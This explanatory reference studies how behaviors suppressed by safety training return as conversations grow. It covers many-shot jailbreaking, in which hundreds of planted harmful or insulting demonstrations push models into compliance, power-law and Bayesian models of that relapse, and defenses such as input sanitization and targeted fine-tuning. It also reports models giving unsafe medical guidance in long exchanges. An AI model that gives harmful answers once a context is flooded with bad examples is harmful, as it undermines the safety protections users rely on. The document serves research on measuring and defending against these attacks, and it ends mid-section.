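# Measuring the Return of Corrected Behavior over Long Conversations with Language Models

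## What it means for a corrected behavior to return within a conversation

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two broad stages of building such a model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing almost any kind of text, including kinds that nobody wants from an assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into a product. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalizes others. Pre-training and post-training both adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside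 the network. Much of post-training aims to make unwanted behaviors rare, such as flattering users with false agreement (sycophancy) or giving dangerous instructions.

Some corrected behaviors return as a conversation grows longer. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so the cause must be in the text in its context.

### What the model reads

The context window is all the text a model can draw on when it writes a reply, including the reply itself. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, compares it to working memory. The model rereads the whole conversation for each new reply. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens.

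That text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to encourage certain behaviors. The system prompt is therefore a second way to correct a model, and it takes much less work than training. The blogger Willison (2025) suggested in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that one can often read such a prompt as a list of things the model did before somebody told it to stop.

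The rest of the context can also change what the model does. If a prompt contains ten English sentences, each with its French translation, and then an eleventh English sentence, the model will most likely translate it. This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples without any update to its weights. It can pick up unwanted tasks the same way. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used further training to suppress a behavior in small models, then tried to bring it back with examples in the context alone. They also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a public model. Post-training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behavior, but enough examples still brought it out.

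### Return, and what it is not

A corrected behavior is one that further training or a standing instruction has made rare at the start of a conversation. Return, or relapse, is its reappearance later in the same conversation, with the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes return in this sense when it warns that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges.

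Since a conversation does not change the weights, a new one should start from the old baseline, whether the earlier one made the behavior better or worse. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tested the case where the behavior improved. The experimenters criticized models for harmful answers, and every model acknowledged the harm and came to agree with the criticism within the session. When the experimenters put the original prompts to four low-refusal models in fresh sessions, the same day and again a week later, the models answered at least 99% of the time.

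A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but the internal activity it computes from the text can change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), this activity shifted a great deal as a conversation went on. Adding one exchange at the end, in which the model criticized its own earlier replies, partly reversed the shift.

A behavior that the correction never removed is easy to mistake for one that returned. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) used 500 medical scenarios in which a user with a serious condition announces a plan to self-treat, asks for medication, and then follows up twice. A language model generated the scenarios following the researchers' scheme, and physicians reviewed them. Jamil and Schmitt ran eight other models through all 500, for a total of 4,000 conversations, and found actionable, unsafe guidance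 somewhere in 71.6% of them. That figure is not a rate of return, because 26.4% of the conversations were already unsafe at the first reply. Of the 2,915 conversations with a strictly safe first reply, 61.4% turned unsafe later. This is closer to a rate of return but still not quite one, because the behavior was already common in first replies, and the conversations that began safely may have had easier opening questions.

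The other is a behavior that later fine-tuning restores. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) deals with this case: public models that lost some of their safety behavior when third parties trained them further, for instance on code or cybersecurity tasks. Here the weights have changed, so the loss is present from the first message of every conversation. A correction can also behave differently under the two kinds of test. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model scored 78.90 on some material before researchers trained it to forget that material and 0.00 afterwards. Five examples in the context raised the score to only 0.01. (Five is a small dose, so this doesn't rule out an effect from hundreds.)

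*Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) and *StateWise* (2026) use "relapse" in another sense. In both, a user sets a rule, such as "no commas", and later withdraws it, and "relapse" means that the model keeps following it. The behavior had not been made rare beforehand, so these numbers are not comparable with rates of return.

### Three rates and a recovery fraction

Suppose a model shows some unwanted behavior in 14% of its replies at turn 40. Whether that is a small leak or a complete collapse of the correction depends on two other numbers: how often the behavior appeared before the correction, and how often it appears at turn 1 after the correction. Write $p_0$ for the rate before correction, $p_1$ for the rate at turn 1 after it, and $p_t$ for the rate at turn $t$. The recovery fraction is then

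$$R(t) = \frac{p_t - p_1}{p_0 - p_1}$$

The fraction of the correction that has been lost is the increase in the behavior's rate since turn 1, divided by the decrease that the correction originally produced. If the rate is 60% before correction, 2% at turn 1 and 14% at turn 40, the fraction at turn 40 is (14 − 2) / (60 − 2) = 12/58, or about 21%. Zero means that the correction holds as well as it did at turn 1, and one means that the behavior is back at its old rate. A negative value means that the behavior is rarer than it was at turn 1.

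The name and notation are this reference's own, but the ratio has the same form as the "performance gap recovered" used in research on training strong models with weak supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits that measure to Burns and colleagues. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that the measure stops making sense if its two reference values are in the wrong order. $R(t)$ has the same limitation, because there is nothing to recover if the correction never lowered the rate. The "recovery rate" in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) is a different quantity, the accuracy that one model regains through retraining divided by the accuracy that another model regains.

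Getting the three rates is harder than the formula suggests.

- **The same test at every point.** If the question at turn 40 is more tempting than the question at turn 1, the rate will rise without any return. This limits what one can conclude from Jamil and Schmitt's data, where the second and third user messages reframe the request.
- **Access to the uncorrected model.** For a system prompt this is easy: remove the prompt and run the test again. For post-training it takes the earlier version of the model, which developers have and outsiders usually don't. Arora and colleagues could make their comparison because both versions of Llama were public.
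- **Drift in the uncorrected model.** That model may change over a long conversation too. If its rate climbs from 60% at turn 1 to 80% at turn 40, then 14% is only 15% of the way back. It seems best to run both versions through the same conversations and report both baselines.
- **Enough conversations.** Two cases in 100 give a turn-1 rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. That alone moves the recovery fraction in the example between roughly 13% and 23%.

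### Turns, tokens and shots

The "$t$" in these formulas could be the number of turns, the context length, or the number of shots, and a study can plot return against any of them. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Context length is the number of tokens the model reads before it answers. A shot is one example exchange in the context that demonstrates the behavior.

In an ordinary conversation, the numbers of turns, tokens and shots increase together. Every turn adds a message and a reply to the context, and earlier ones normally stay there in full, so after 40 turns of 500 tokens each, the model has 20,000 tokens to read. Shots can accumulate too, because if the behavior returns at turn 12, that reply is in the context from turn 13 onward and can act as an unplanned demonstration. If the behavior's rate rises with the turn number, any of the three might therefore be the cause.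 Length could plausibly have its own effect, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows ("context rot"), and a model that recalls its instructions less well may follow them less well.

Researchers can vary the number of tokens and the number of turns separately. Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, prompted models with hundreds of demonstrations, or shots, of undesirable behavior and found that the effect followed a power law in the number of shots. A single message can hold all of these, so shots and tokens can rise while the turn count stays at one. A user who pastes in a long report also adds tokens without adding turns. Compaction, in which the software replaces earlier conversation with a summary, shortens the context while the turn count keeps rising. Some chat interfaces also drop the oldest text when the context window fills up, so a researcher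 who knows only that a conversation in an app has reached turn 200 may not know much about what the model read.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) provides direct evidence that the number of turns can be harmless on its own. A simulated user pressed a wrong answer on the model over several turns, and the experimenters measured how much of the effect survived a reset. The surviving effect averaged 0.303 across fourteen pairings of model and dataset. It was −0.007 when neutral reminders to be factual replaced the pressure for the same number of turns, so the damage came from the content of the turns, at least for this behavior.

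### Three outcomes that can disagree

A study must also choose which outcome to measure. One is the per-turn rate, which is the share of all conversations that show the behavior at a given turn, regardless of what happened in earlier turns. Another is the share of conversations with at least one return by that turn. A third is the time to first return. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) defines the equivalent for safety failures as the first turn at which a failure occurs, or infinity if none does.

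If a model has a 1% chance of showing the behavior at every turn, regardless of what came earlier, that chance never rises and the recovery fraction stays at zero. But the chance of the behavior appearing at least once in 50 turns is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%.

| Turns so far | Per-turn rate | At least one instance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% |

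A claim that four in ten long conversations with this model go wrong would be true, but it would not be evidence that long conversations weaken the correction. If a single bad answer could harm a user, the 39.5% is still the relevant figure for that user.

The calculation assumes that turns are independent. If instead 1% of conversations show the behavior at every turn and the other 99% never do, the per-turn rate is still a constant 1%, but only 1% of conversations show the behavior within 50 turns. Finding the share of affected conversations therefore requires records that follow each conversation across its turns, not just the per-turn curve.

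Nearly flat curves occur in practice. In *StateWise*, models re-enacted withdrawn rules at a rate between 0.09 and 0.13 on every turn after the withdrawal. This is relapse in the other sense of the word, but the same arithmetic applies. If the chance of relapse is an independent 11% on each turn, the chance of at least one relapse over ten turns is 69%.

In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, the outcomes even moved in opposite directions. The per-turn unsafe rate rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third, partly because 495 conversations returned to a safe answer. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply cannot fall, and it ended at 71.6%. The choice of outcome also affects which model looks safer. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order between the ranking by first-reply failures and the ranking by later collapse.

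Counts of first failures at each turn also need to be compared with the number of runs that have not yet failed. *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for AI sales agents, lists the turn of first failure for 8,815 failing runs out of 10,944. Turn 1 accounts for 5.34% of them, turn 3 for 42.62% and turn 6 for only 1.34%. The risk at turn 6 was still higher than at turn 1, because few runs had lasted that long without failing. At least 5.3% of those runs failed at turn 6, compared with 4.3% of all runs at turn 1. In survival analysis, this corrected figure is called the hazard, and conversations that end before any failure are treated as censored.

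## The power law in the number of demonstrations

Anil et al. designed their many-shot experiments to study an attack, but they also measured return, because post-training had made the demonstrated behaviors rare in the models they used. The models date from 2023, so the specific numbers are outdated and matter less than the shape of the power law and the effect of further training on it.

### Questions and measures

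The study used three sets of questions. The first contained requests that break the usage policies of large AI companies, in four categories. A model without safety training wrote about 10,000 of them, and the researchers checked 200 per category by hand. The second contained yes/no items about malign personality traits, mainly psychopathy, from an existing dataset. The third contained 568 harmless questions written by people, such as one about Cantonese opera. For these, the unwanted behavior was replying with an insult.

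The sampled rate is the share of a model's sampled answers that are bad. Anil et al. used Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to grade answers automatically, and its verdicts matched the hand labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies to harmful requests. Sampled rates carry little information near zero. The published rates for harmful requests are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 questions per data point. Zero bad answers in 256 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, so two models could differ a hundredfold below that level and both score 0%.

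The study therefore also used negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which doesn't require the model to produce a bad answer at all. The researchers took a bad answer prepared in advance and computed how probable the model found it:

$$\text{NLL} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right]$$

Here $q_i$ and $a_i$ are the questions and answers in the $n$ demonstrations, $q^*$ is the final question, and $a^*$ is the prepared answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many choices of questions and demonstrations. A lower NLL means that the model is more likely to give the prepared answer. The measure also takes little compute. The model assigns a probability to every answer in the prompt, so one pass over 100 question-answer pairs yields 100 measurements, each with one more example before it than the last.

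NLL measures how improbable one specific answer is, though, not how often the model gives a bad answer. For a one-word answer the two are close, since an NLL of 1 is a probability of 37% and an NLL of 0.1 is a probability of 90%. For a longer answer, the researchers added up the NLL of every token, and the exact wording of a long answer is always improbable. On the insult questions the NLL stayed around 100 or higher, and an NLL of 100 is a probability of roughly $10^{-43}$. Yet Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies after only about 8 shots, because there are countless ways to word an insult and the NLL covers only one of them.

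Averaging NLL across questions adds another gap between NLL and the rate of bad answers, even for yes/no items. Suppose a model gives the bad answer with probability 50% on one question and 0.01% on another. The expected rate is 25%, but the average NLL is 4.95, which converts back to 0.7%. NLL is good for detecting changes and comparing curves, but estimating how many users will see the behavior still requires sampling.

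### The formula

Anil et al. plotted NLL against the number of shots with logarithmic scales on both axes. With enough shots, the points fell along nearly straight lines in all three settings. They fitted this law:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The number of shots is $n$. The constant $C$ sets the height of the curve, and at one shot the NLL equals $C + K$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls: each doubling of the shots multiplies the part above $K$ by $2^{-\alpha}$, which is about 0.71 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. $K$ is the floor that the NLL approaches as the shots increase without limit. If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms gives

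$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

This is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ and intercept $\log C$. If $K$ is positive, the curve levels off.

The formula cannot be used at zero shots, where $n^{-\alpha}$ is infinite. Anil et al. describe the intercept as measuring the zero-shot likelihood, but strictly it is the level at one shot. In an appendix they fit a bounded version, $C(1 + n/n_c)^{-\alpha} + K$, which is finite at zero and nearly flat until $n$ approaches the extra parameter $n_c$. This version fit the psychopathy items well even at small $n$, though they concede that the extra parameter alone might explain the better fit. Arora et al. replace the power law with a formula from Bayesian statistics.

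The same shape appeared on six question-answering tests unrelated to safety, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. So the return of a corrected behavior through demonstrations looks like ordinary in-context learning rather than a defect specific to safety training. If the same mechanism is responsible for both, a defense that blocks the return may also damage the model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

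Anil et al. also derived a power law from a toy model in which one component of the network averages information over all the shots. As shots accumulate, that average becomes more stable, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. This makes a power law unsurprising, but it doesn't explain the particular curves, because the toy model fixes the exponent at 1 and the fitted exponents differed between models.

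### What the 2023 models did

For harmful requests to Claude 2.0, the sampled rates of bad answers were as follows.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
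| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil et al. summarize the results for Claude 2.0 as no effect at 5 shots and a consistent effect at 256. This summary fits the harmful requests if 39% of replies counts as consistent. It fits the insults less well, since those passed 50% at about 8 shots and 90% at 256.

They also report no plateau in the harmful-response rate up to prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. This is clearer in some categories than in others. Between 128 and 205 shots, the rate for deceptive content rose by 21 percentage points, while the rate for discrimination rose by 3, which is about the size of the sampling error.

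The comparison of models from different companies used the personality items. About 128 shots were enough to make all five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give psychopathic answers nearly 100% of the time. Of the three tests, this one is the easiest to push to an extreme, because the model only has to choose between yes and no.

A separate part of the team repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of them at 128 shots, near the bottom of the table's range for that number of shots. This is reassuring, but a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

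Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a bad answer. It isn't clear how general this is. An appendix to the same study covers an older family of models, where a single exponent for all sizes fitted two ordinary tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, and only the floor changed with size. But the single-exponent formula failed on the psychopathy items.

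### Training raised the intercept and left the exponent alone

The finding that matters most for return concerns training. Anil et al. measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and again during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose. The NLL of a bad answer was higher at one shot, so the behavior was rarer at the start. The exponent stayed about the same, so each doubling of the shots still lowered the NLL in about the same proportion as before. (One figure caption has the intercept decreasing, perhaps because it refers to the probability of the behavior. The main text has the NLL intercept increasing.)

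Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's choices, which would raise the NLL of any unusual answer, good or bad. The researchers tested for this by flattening the model's output probabilities. That undid only a small part of the increase in NLL, so most of it seems specific to the behavior.

They then trained directly against the problem, using fine-tuning data with contexts of one to ten shots. Some contexts had bad examples and some had good ones, but the final answer was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 shots, the intercept rose again and the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning with contexts of up to ten shots, on a smaller model of the Claude 2.0 family, gave the same result. One exponent did fall to about zero after the fine-tuning. Good examples no longer made good answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give those answers without examples.

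The consequence is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let $K$ be zero, and count the behavior as having returned once the NLL has fallen to some target $L$. Setting $C n^{-\alpha} = L$ and solving for the number of shots gives

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $L = 1$, a one-word answer has a 37% chance. With $C = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold for $L = 1$ is $4^2 = 16$ shots. Raising $C$ to 8 with $\alpha$ still at 0.5 increases the threshold to $8^2 = 64$ shots. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.25 with $C$ still at 4 increases it to $4^4 = 256$. The table's percentages are the probability of the bad one-word answer.

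| $C$ | $\alpha$ | 1 shot | 16 shots | 64 shots | 256 shots | Shots until NLL = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 37% | 61% | 78% | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.03% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.8% | 14% | 24% | 37% | 256 |

A developer who tested only at one shot would choose the model with the higher intercept, because the behavior is about 50 times rarer in that model at one shot. But it ties with the lower-exponent model at 16 shots and is worse at every higher count. A test at the start of a conversation can therefore favor the correction that works less well in long conversations.

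In this example, each doubling of $C$ multiplies the threshold by four. Anil et al. accept that this might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, but context windows have since grown. At 500 tokens per shot, 64 shots take up 32,000 tokens and 256 shots take up 128,000, and both fit easily in a window of a million. Only a change in $\alpha$ or $K$ could protect a model at every length. If $K$ were higher than $L$, the NLL would never reach the target, but the researchers saw no significant change in $K$ during training either.

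The evidence for an unchanged exponent does not rule out a modest flattening. The paper gives no error bars, on the grounds that trends matter more here than precise values, so "about the same" is a judgment about fitted lines. The tests after targeted training stopped at 30 shots. With long answers, much of the NLL may also come from unpredictable wording, which belongs in $K$, and over so short a range a change in $\alpha$ is hard to tell from a change in $K$. The claim that the intercept moved much more than the slope still seems safe.

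### A study that did change the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the power law and then tried two defenses. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.

Input sanitization removes the markers in a user's message that normally separate the user's words from the model's, so invented exchanges look less like the model's own earlier replies. The other defense, fine-tuning, used about 4,000 examples. Some were contexts full of harmful answers or insults that ended in a proper refusal or a polite reply. Others were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

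Two language models judged the replies at the largest number of shots tested, which was 48 for most question sets and 28 for one. The table gives the range across judges and question sets.

| Defense | Effect on the NLL curve | Appropriate replies, harmful requests | Appropriate replies, insult set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | NLL falls as shots increase | 54–79% | 3–4% |
| Sanitization | Flatter slope for harmful requests; higher NLL but no flatter slope for insults | 99–100% | 27–46% |
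| Fine-tuning | Slope flat or slightly rising on three of four sets | 96–99% | 97–100% |
| Both | Similar slopes, with the highest NLL on three of four sets | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Sanitization worked well where it changed the slope, but most replies were still insulting where it didn't. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because the model was weak and may not have recognized the reformatted examples as a conversation. A stronger model might recognize them.

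Fine-tuning was the more reliable of the two methods. On one set of harmful requests, however, the NLL still fell as the number of shots increased, and the researchers projected that the model would begin to comply at roughly 256 shots. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the longest context they used.

Fine-tuning did little harm on most tests. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, did equally well on a task that it could only learn from examples, and scored 7.73 against 7.85 on a benchmark of conversation quality, a difference well within chance. But when the judges compared replies side by side in long, harmless conversations, they preferred the original model about 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned one about 18–23%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the original's explanatory, list-heavy style. When the judges rated replies one at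 a time, they found the fine-tuned model's just as acceptable.

Fine-tuning flattened the slope here but not in the earlier study. Ackerman and Panickssery credit their use of training examples in altered formats, without which the model did not generalize beyond its training set. The length of the training contexts may matter as much. Theirs ran from 8 shots to 49 or 65, depending on the behavior, and they tested up to 48, while Anil et al. trained on at most 10 shots and tested up to 30. Both results could be right if training flattens the curve over the lengths it covers and does little beyond them. Testing a model at several times its longest training context would settle this, and Ackerman and Panickssery note that a decline might appear at higher shot counts than they could try.

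Correcting the model by instruction also helped in the 2024 study. With 205 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 61% of the time. A written warning placed before and after the prompt reduced this to 2%. Anil et al. compared only the rates, so we can't tell whether the warning changed the intercept or the exponent. They also did not establish how much the warning might reduce the model's usefulness.

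### Tests on newer models

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) extends the curve for Llama 3.1 8B to 256 shots on HarmBench. A harmfulness score rose sharply between 8 and 32 shots and then leveled off. This differs from Claude 2.0's steady climb, but a score with a maximum can level off while the NLL of a particular answer keeps falling.

The same work describes how sampled rates can mislead. Some graders count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so they also count gibberish. Others look for harmful content, but a model may repeat harmful text from the hundreds of examples in its prompt without answering the question. Either error could make the corrected behavior appear to return more often as the number of shots grows.

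Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, add a second variable: the amount of computation spent on reasoning. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, tested two early ones from OpenAI, o1-mini and o1-preview. The model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text containing many examples answered incorrectly, for instance with 42 every time. They recorded how often the model gave the wrong answer and how this varied with the number of example tokens and the amount of reasoning computation.

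More reasoning generally lowered the success rate of the examples, although in some cases the rate rose at first. Results were mixed across several kinds of attack for requests that violate real safety policies, where it's often unclear what counts as a violation. A law in $n$ alone can't describe such a model, because the effect of the same 100 shots depends on the reasoning budget. NLL also becomes awkward to use, since the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning the model writes before it.

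In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested, on much more recent models, whether a few harmful answers on one subject make a model give misaligned answers on unrelated ones. They showed the same eight answers either as demonstrations of how the assistant behaves or as documents to consult. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the demonstrations produced misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller difference, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none.

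On Gemini, the effect of bad financial advice was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened as more examples made the model refuse more often. This is the reverse of the 2024 pattern, but it doesn't refute the power law, because it concerns the spread of behavior to new subjects rather than the return of the demonstrated behavior. It is still a reason not to assume that more demonstrations always produce more of any unwanted behavior, or that a threshold such as 128 shots applies to a current model.

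### From demonstrations to real conversations

The demonstrations in the 2024 experiments were invented exchanges sent in a single query, and the model under test had not written any of the bad answers. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to write the first bad answer itself. The power law curve starts at one shot, so it doesn't show how that happens and describes, at most, what follows a first return.

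Even there, the chance of another bad reply rises slowly at first. If each of the invented model's own bad replies counts as one shot, then with $C = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance of another after the first is 1.8% per turn, so the average wait is about 55 turns. After four bad replies, the chance is about 14% and the average wait is about 7 turns. With these numbers, bad replies could eventually lead to more and more of them, but a single one would rarely start that process.

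In a real conversation the behavior may return even more slowly, because the conversation also contains good replies, whereas nearly every example in the experiments was bad. Anil et al. did try placing 20 refusals before 205 bad examples, but this lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 61% to 54%, which shows that a few good replies can't outweigh hundreds of bad ones. A long conversation with one bad reply in forty has the opposite mixture, and the power law has no term for the proportion of good replies.

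One kind of slip does not necessarily lead to another. When Anil et al. gave Claude 2.0 only examples of discrimination, it did not become more willing to help with deception. Examples from a wide range of other categories did make it more willing.

Liu and colleagues came closer to the form of a real conversation by putting the harmful answers into the message history as the assistant's own earlier turns. With a neutral final message, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at most 4.8% of the time. When the final message included an instruction to keep to the style and attitude of the previous replies, Gemini's rate rose by roughly 45 percentage points, and Grok's reached 35% after financial advice and 19% after advice on extreme sports. Users seldom give such an instruction. The earlier turns were still planted, and the experiment measured spread to new subjects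 rather than repetition of the same behavior.

A more direct test would use bad replies that the model itself wrote. It would compare the model's next turn with the same turn in a copy of the conversation where each bad reply had been replaced with a good one. The two versions would need to be equally long, since there is some evidence that length can matter more than what the demonstrations contain.

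## Why demonstrations revive suppressed behavior: the Bayesian account

The power law describes how a corrected behavior returns as shots accumulate, but it doesn't explain why training leaves the behavior recoverable.

One explanation is that a base model learns in pre-training to use the beginning of a text to work out what kind of text it is. It needs to do this to continue many kinds of text well. A page that opens like a physics exam, for example, will probably go on like one. On this view, post-training makes "polite assistant" a very strong default, but the model can still continue insulting text. A hundred examples of insults in the conversation are evidence that the default is wrong this time.

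Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They write the model's output distribution as a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $\mathbb{P}_-$ before the model reads anything. A prompt changes the components' weights. The paper proves that if the components differ enough, some prompt can make the model act like $\mathbb{P}_-$ for any $\alpha > 0$. Under further assumptions, the same holds for a model with a protective system prompt and for a user who can send only short messages over many turns. These theorems are about adversarial prompts, so they don't show that ordinary conversations have the same effect.

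### A two-hypothesis example

Suppose there are only two kinds of text: bad text, which contains the behavior, and ordinary text, which almost never does. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\text{odds of bad text after } n \text{ shots} = \text{prior odds} \times r^n$$

The prior odds are the odds before any examples. The likelihood ratio $r$ is how many times more probable each example is in bad text than in ordinary text.

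Let the prior odds be one in a million and let $r$ be 2. Ten shots multiply the odds by 1,024, which leaves the probability of bad text at about 0.1%, so a developer who tested only up to ten shots would rarely have seen any. Twenty shots multiply the odds by 1,048,576, which makes them about even. After 25 shots the probability is 97%.

Suppose that further training lowers the prior odds to one in $10^{12}$. The behavior is then a million times rarer at the start, but the odds become even after about 40 shots, which is only 20 more than before. In general, cutting the prior odds by a factor $f$ adds $\log f / \log r$ to the number of shots needed to reach even odds, whatever the starting odds.

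### The scaling law term by term

Arora and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula that they could fit to data:

$$\mathbb{E}[p(\sigma \mid D)] = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

The left side is the expected probability of the next example $\sigma$, given a document $D$ that already contains $n$ examples.

- $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors of the demonstrated task and of the alternatives.
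- $P^+$ is the per-example probability, meaning how probable an example is if the demonstrated task is the right one. $P^-$ is how probable the same example is under the alternatives.
- $K$ is the efficiency coefficient, which sets how much each example counts. (It has nothing to do with the $K$ in the power law, which was the floor.)

The exponent $Kn$ comes from multiplying the probabilities of the examples so far, and the extra 1 in the numerator's exponents accounts for the next example. The expression is a weighted average of $P^+$ and $P^-$. The ratio of the weight on $P^+$ to the weight on $P^-$ is $(\rho^+/\rho^-)(P^+/P^-)^{Kn}$, which is the two-hypothesis formula with $r = (P^+/P^-)^K$. As $n$ grows, the average approaches $P^+$, so the priors affect when the behavior returns, and $P^+$ determines how strong it eventually gets.

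A textbook Bayesian learner would have $K = 1$. Arora and colleagues added the coefficient $K$ because models read token by token and some examples are more informative than others. For psychopathy questions on the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted $K$ is 0.064, so about 16 examples count as one. If bad text made an answer 55,000 times more probable than ordinary text did, a textbook learner would multiply its odds in favor of bad text by 55,000 at every shot, while a learner with this $K$ would only double them.

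In the formula, training that only makes a behavior improbable (reweighting) changes the priors, while training that removes the behavior lowers $P^+$. After removal, the behavior stays weak even when the examples leave no doubt about what kind of text this is.

### Small models trained on synthetic data

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on a problem where they knew the true priors. They generated sequences of symbols from five hidden Markov models, simple random processes with unobserved internal states, and used all five equally often. They then trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million parameters. A shot was a short sequence from one of the five processes, and the outcome was the probability the model gave the correct last symbol. Models with fewer than three layers didn't learn from the examples. In the deeper models, the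 fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as the true priors were.

To suppress a behavior, the researchers trained the models further in favor of one process and against the other four. The table gives each law's error as a percentage of the average value it was predicting. The logistic curve, like the bounded power law, levels off at low shot counts.

| Law | Before suppression, full curve | Before suppression, extrapolated from first 5% | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Seven public models |
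|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.74% | 6.21% | 6.95% | 8.47% | 16.75% |
| Bounded power | 2.72% | 11.38% | 6.87% | 8.39% | 16.37% |
| Logistic | 2.68% | 8.14% | 6.84% | 8.34% | 15.99% |
| Bayesian | 2.79% | 4.93% | 7.04% | 8.52% | 16.28% |

The Bayesian law makes the best predictions only when extrapolating from very little data. The power law made better predictions for the three deepest models when given the first 10% of the curve instead of 5%, and for four of the five depths when given half the curve. Still, a developer with a short test would want to forecast from a few shots.

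Supervised fine-tuning used only sequences from the favored process. A small amount moved the priors sharply toward that process but hardly changed the per-example probabilities, so examples could still bring back the other four. With larger amounts, $P^+$ for those four also fell, which under the law means that enough fine-tuning removes a behavior.

Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. The effect of size on $P^+$ is less clear. According to the main text, $P^+$ changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size, but according to a figure caption, it changed more slowly in larger models. When the researchers gave every model the same number of training steps instead of the same amount of computation, the small models were undertrained, which made larger models look more resistant to suppression than they were.

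The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It lowered $P^+$ for all five processes, so it changed more than the priors, but it also damaged the process it was supposed to favor.

The fitted parameters are least reliable in the cases where they suggest that the behavior is gone. The Bayesian law's error grew from about 3–5% after the least fine-tuning to about 11% after the most, and the other laws did no better.

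### Instruction-tuned models

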